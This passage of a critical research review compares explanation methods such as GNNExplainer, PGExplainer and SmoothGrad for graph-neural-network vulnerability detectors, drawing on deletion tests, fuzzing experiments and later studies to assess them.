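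The order of the nodes then depends on tiny differences, or on how the program breaks ties. This would also explain the high robustness. The researchers dropped up to 75% of the edges, and the highest possible score on their scale is about 0.75, so a score of 0.71 means that roughly 95% of the top nodes stayed the same on average. An explanation that hardly changes when most of the edges are removed may not depend on the edges. I would not count robustness as an advantage without checking that the scores differ between nodes. Integrated gradients, which had the best robustness overall, also had sparsity scores between 0.14 and 0.19 on all three detectors.

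Ganz and colleagues describe graph-specific methods as generally better at contrastivity. GNN-LRP had the highest score of the twelve methods on Devign and ReVeal, but random nodes scored higher on both. The node types include the names of individual functions, and a rare name often appears in only one of the two groups, so a varied selection of nodes gets a high score by chance. On BGNN4VD, Ganz and colleagues state that all feature-based methods scored below the baseline of 0.18, but in their table five of them scored between 0.21 and 0.30, higher than the three graph-specific methods.

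The clearest advantage of GNNExplainer and PGExplainer is their sparsity on ReVeal, but speed is the graph-specific group's most obvious weakness. The plain gradient took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per graph and integrated gradients took 1.5 to 2.5, while GNNExplainer took 4 to 9 and GNN-LRP took 19 to 33. PGExplainer took 1 to 47 seconds and was slowest on ReVeal's large graphs.

### Relevance at the root

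The methods with very low contrastivity assigned most of the relevance to the root of the syntax tree, which represents the whole function. In the small program with the unchecked input, the root scored about as high as the statement that reads the input. Every function has a root, so highlighting it doesn't help a reviewer find the vulnerability.

Ganz and colleagues deleted the roots to test whether the detectors relied on them. Accuracy fell by only 8% for BGNN4VD, 5% for ReVeal and 0% for Devign. They conclude that the explanations focus on the root but the detectors do not.

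This is probably right, but the numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Devign was less than six percentage points above chance, so it had little accuracy to lose. ReVeal's median graph has 333 nodes, so a fall of 5% from deleting one of them is not obviously small. It would have helped to compare this with the fall from deleting a random node. A small fall also doesn't show that a detector didn't use the root, since neighbouring nodes may contain the same information.

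Ganz and colleagues suggest that the root collects relevance from the nodes below it. This explanation fits methods such as Grad-CAM, which use hidden layers and score the nodes where information arrives. The conversion to node scores may also contribute, because a node near the top of the tree often has many edges, and any rule that adds up edge relevance tends to give it a higher score. On ReVeal, near-ties could also push the root up the ranking if the program stores it first. Deleting the roots cannot show which of these causes is responsible.

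### Which types of edge mattered

The researchers also counted how many of the top 10% of edges were of each type. A vulnerability usually depends on how data and control move through a program, so they expected good explanations to favour data flow, control flow and dependence edges over syntax edges.

On BGNN4VD, SmoothGrad had the best descriptive accuracy, but it gave high relevance only to syntax edges, in both vulnerable and safe code. PGExplainer gave much more relevance to the other edge types. On ReVeal, only GNNExplainer and PGExplainer shifted relevance towards meaningful edges when the code was vulnerable. On Devign, the feature-based methods mostly selected syntax edges and the edges that follow the order of the text.

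Ganz and colleagues take this as evidence that graph-specific methods relate better to the meaning of code. But GNNExplainer and PGExplainer were also the only methods whose edge scores they did not rebuild from node scores. If the root and the nodes just below it score highly, the rebuilt scores favour the edges between them, which are syntax edges. The preference for syntax may therefore be another effect of high scores near the root.

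One example shows that node scores can still lead to the right path. BGNN4VD correctly detected a flaw in the chat server OpenFire that let an attacker make the server send requests to an address they chose. SmoothGrad's top 10% of nodes included the function that receives the request, the call that reads the host name from it, the call that fetches an image from that host, and an if statement where one would expect a check. Adding the control flow and data flow edges between these nodes gave a readable path from the input to the missing check. The edges came from the graph rather than the explanation, but the nodes were enough to find them in this case.

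### Aiming a fuzzer at the explanation

Descriptive accuracy uses the detector to judge explanations of the same detector. In 2023, Ganz and colleagues replaced it with an outside judge, a fuzzer that searches for inputs that crash the program. Their procedure was:

1. Explain why the detector considers a function vulnerable, convert the node scores to scores for lines of code, and keep the ten highest-scored lines.
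2. Give these lines to AFLGo, a fuzzer that prefers inputs whose execution comes closer to chosen targets.
3. Rerun every crash in a debugger that stops whenever the program reaches one of the ten lines.

This gives three measures. The first is the number of distinct crashes the fuzzer finds per execution path. Dividing by the number of paths matters because scattered targets make the fuzzer explore more of the program and hit more unrelated crashes. The second is the share of highlighted lines that the program executes on its way to a crash. The third is the distance between those lines and the crash, which the paper defines as a number of executed statements but reports in seconds.

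The researchers retrained Devign and ReVeal on about a million functions, and their accuracies were 70.3% and 77.9%. They tested SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer on older, vulnerable versions of three open-source programs that were not in the training data (65 of Libxml2, 69 of Libming and 8 of Giflib). Each fuzzing run lasted an hour, and they repeated the experiment five times. The baseline was a random selection of lines from functions already known to be vulnerable, which makes it fairly strong.

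### The fuzzing results

To summarise the first measure, Ganz and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve to the crashes per path over time. A higher number means a steeper rise. The last row is calculated from the others:

| Program and detector | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM | Random lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libming, Devign | 2.15 | 2.00 | 2.14 | 2.01 | 1.98 |
| Libming, ReVeal | 2.06 | 2.04 | 2.16 | 2.09 | 1.98 |
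| Libxml2, Devign | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Libxml2, ReVeal | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Giflib, Devign | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Giflib, ReVeal | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| Average | 1.07 | 0.98 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 0.84 |

The paper recommends graph-specific methods because one of them came first in four of the six comparisons. Two of those four wins were by 0.01 and 0.02, and the paper gives no standard deviations for these numbers. PGExplainer had the lowest average of the four methods. On Libxml2, GNNExplainer scored far higher than the other methods with Devign, but lower than randomly chosen lines with ReVeal.

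The other two measures separate the methods more clearly:

| Method | Highlighted lines executed before the crash | Distance to the crash (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 15.5% | 0.084 |
| SmoothGrad | 11.1% | 0.077 |
| PGExplainer | 10.0% | 0.088 |
| Grad-CAM | 9.3% | 0.097 |
| Random lines | 8.2% | 0.124 |

The lines of code that GNNExplainer selected were almost twice as likely as random lines to be on the execution path to a crash, while those that SmoothGrad selected were closest to the crash. SmoothGrad beat PGExplainer on both measures, so the evidence for graph-specific methods comes largely from GNNExplainer. Even with GNNExplainer, most of the selected lines were never executed before the crash.

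The study also includes LineVul and VulDeeLocator, two detectors that read code as a sequence of tokens and have built-in explanations. Ganz's doctoral thesis, *Software Defect Localization Using Explainable Deep Learning* (2023), reports averages of 1.04 and 1.02 for them on the first measure, compared with 1.96 to 2.15 for the four separate explanation methods, and concludes that the built-in explanations did far worse. This gap is very probably due to a calculation error. LineVul and VulDeeLocator have one value per program, so dividing their sums by three is correct. The other methods have six values each, and dividing their sums by three instead of six gives exactly the four averages in the thesis, although three of them appear next to the wrong method. With the right divisor, all six averages lie between 0.98 and 1.07.

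A further experiment measured how long fuzzers took to reproduce seven known vulnerabilities. With the lines SmoothGrad selected for Devign as targets, the fuzzer took less than three minutes for one flaw in Libxml2, while AFL, an ordinary fuzzer without targets, took 13 minutes. For one flaw in Libming, the targeted fuzzer took three and a half hours, and AFL had found nothing after 24 hours. Such a speedup would be useful in practice, but the experiment did not test random lines from the same functions as targets. Some of the time saved may come from knowing which function to attack, which does not require an explanation.

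### Why the two studies disagree

Ganz and colleagues present the 2023 result as a contradiction of the 2021 study. It conflicts with the 2021 results for descriptive accuracy, but the practical advice hardly changed. The 2021 paper already recommended GNNExplainer or PGExplainer for locating vulnerabilities, because of their sparse explanations and their choice of edges.

Much of that conflict arises because deletion shows what the detector depends on, while crashes show where the program fails. In Libxml2, for example, one function counts the characters of a string, and the counter overflows on line 6 and becomes negative if the string is very long. A second function then reserves too little memory on line 26, and the program crashes on line 31 when memcpy writes past the end of that memory.

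SmoothGrad highlighted lines 6 and 8, and GNNExplainer highlighted line 26. ReVeal stopped reporting a vulnerability when the researchers removed lines 6 and 8, but not when they removed line 26. SmoothGrad's explanation therefore describes ReVeal better, while GNNExplainer's is closer to the crash. If a detector relies on irrelevant features, a faithful explanation should do badly in the fuzzing test, so that test partly measures the detector.

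The lines closest to the crash may not be the most useful ones. A programmer might want to start at line 6, where the number overflows. The fuzzing test also covers only flaws that make a program crash within the time limit, so it would miss a flaw that leaks data without crashing the program.

The second study also used different training data and a better version of Devign. It left out CAM and integrated gradients, which had the highest descriptive accuracy on ReVeal and Devign in 2021. It selected ten lines per function instead of a percentage of nodes, and it reduced the weight of nodes that span many lines, which should have weakened the influence of the root.

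Neither study isolates the effect of converting edge scores to node scores, which is another difference between the methods. In the 2023 study, the harmonic mean favoured nodes with few edges in GNNExplainer's results, while SmoothGrad's node scores came directly from the features. GNNExplainer's lead in executed lines could therefore come from its masks, from the harmonic mean or from both. Researchers could test this by converting the same masks with several rules and checking each set of lines against the crashes already recorded. This would take much less work than repeating the whole experiment, though the recorded crashes would slightly favour the rule that produced the fuzzer's original targets.

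### Later work on explaining detectors

In *Beyond Fidelity*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compared explanations with labelled lines of code. They applied GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, GNN-LRP, Grad-CAM and DeepLift to Devign, ReVeal and two other graph-based detectors. DeepLift passes relevance back through the network, as layer-wise relevance propagation does, but measures that relevance against a reference input. They used only vulnerable code that the detector had correctly recognised, and measured what share of the labelled nodes was among the explanation's top one, three, five or seven nodes.

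One study distinguishes triggering lines, where the flaw takes effect, from fixing lines, which a repair changes. In one of its examples, a program reserves space for 50 characters and later tries to copy almost 100 out of it. The copying line triggers the flaw, but the fix is to reserve more space several lines earlier. The fuzzing test's distance measure favours triggering lines, but a programmer repairing the code also needs the fixing lines.

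Most methods found few triggering lines or fixing lines. For triggering lines in artificial test programs, Grad-CAM reached about 80% on one detector, but the other four methods were worse than random in most cases. For fixing lines in real projects, all five methods were clearly worse than random on ReVeal and Devign.

Fidelity, measured by masking the features of the top nodes, was a poor predictor of how many triggering lines a method found. DeepLift had the highest fidelity on two detectors, yet found fewer triggering lines than random selection. For GNNExplainer on the IVDetect detector, fidelity ranged from 74% to 92%, but coverage of triggering lines ranged from 7% to 64%.

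Cheng and colleagues offer a reason for the poor coverage of triggering lines. The same copying line occurs in both the vulnerable and the repaired program, so it does not help a detector tell them apart, and a faithful explanation might rightly ignore it. This reasoning doesn't apply to fixing lines, which differ between the two versions.

The problem seems to lie partly in the detectors. Cheng and colleagues repaired some vulnerable programs by hand, in ways that did not occur in the training data. The detectors still classified many of the repaired programs as vulnerable, a mistake they made less often with the original patches. They had apparently learned what the usual patches look like rather than what makes code safe. Ganz reports similar evidence from changing layout, names and other details that do not affect a program's behaviour. ReVeal's performance fell by about 20% on code altered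 in this way.

This suggests improving the detector before comparing explanations of it, as *VISION* (2025) does. It uses a large language model to change code just enough to reverse its label, then trains a GNN on the resulting pairs. Because the two versions in a pair differ only slightly, the network has less opportunity to learn from a project's style or naming. The benchmark contains 27,556 real and altered samples for one common type of flaw, the failure to check input properly. The framework also uses graph-based explanations to identify the statements behind a prediction. If the training works as intended, faithful explanations and explanations that find the flaw should agree more often, so it should matter less whether explanations are tested by deletion or by crashes.

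Other researchers base the explanation on the detector's own structure. *Explainable Vulnerability Detection in C/C++ Using Edge-Aware Graph Attention Networks* (2025) includes each edge's type when calculating attention weights, so a data flow edge and a syntax edge between the same two nodes can get different weights. It combines attention weights with input gradients to identify influential nodes and edges, so an analyst can see which connection mattered without deriving edge scores from node scores. The paper evaluates the detector on the ReVeal data with 30 random splits, which is more careful than using a single split but tests the detector's stability more directly than the correctness of its explanations.

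*Software Vulnerability Detection Using a Lightweight Graph Neural Network* (2026) criticises several recent detectors for being too heavy or too narrowly focused on explanation. It contributes a smaller detector, so it does not help in choosing between explanation methods. A smaller network would, however, reduce the computation that some of these methods need, particularly GNNExplainer, which runs the network many times for every function it explains.
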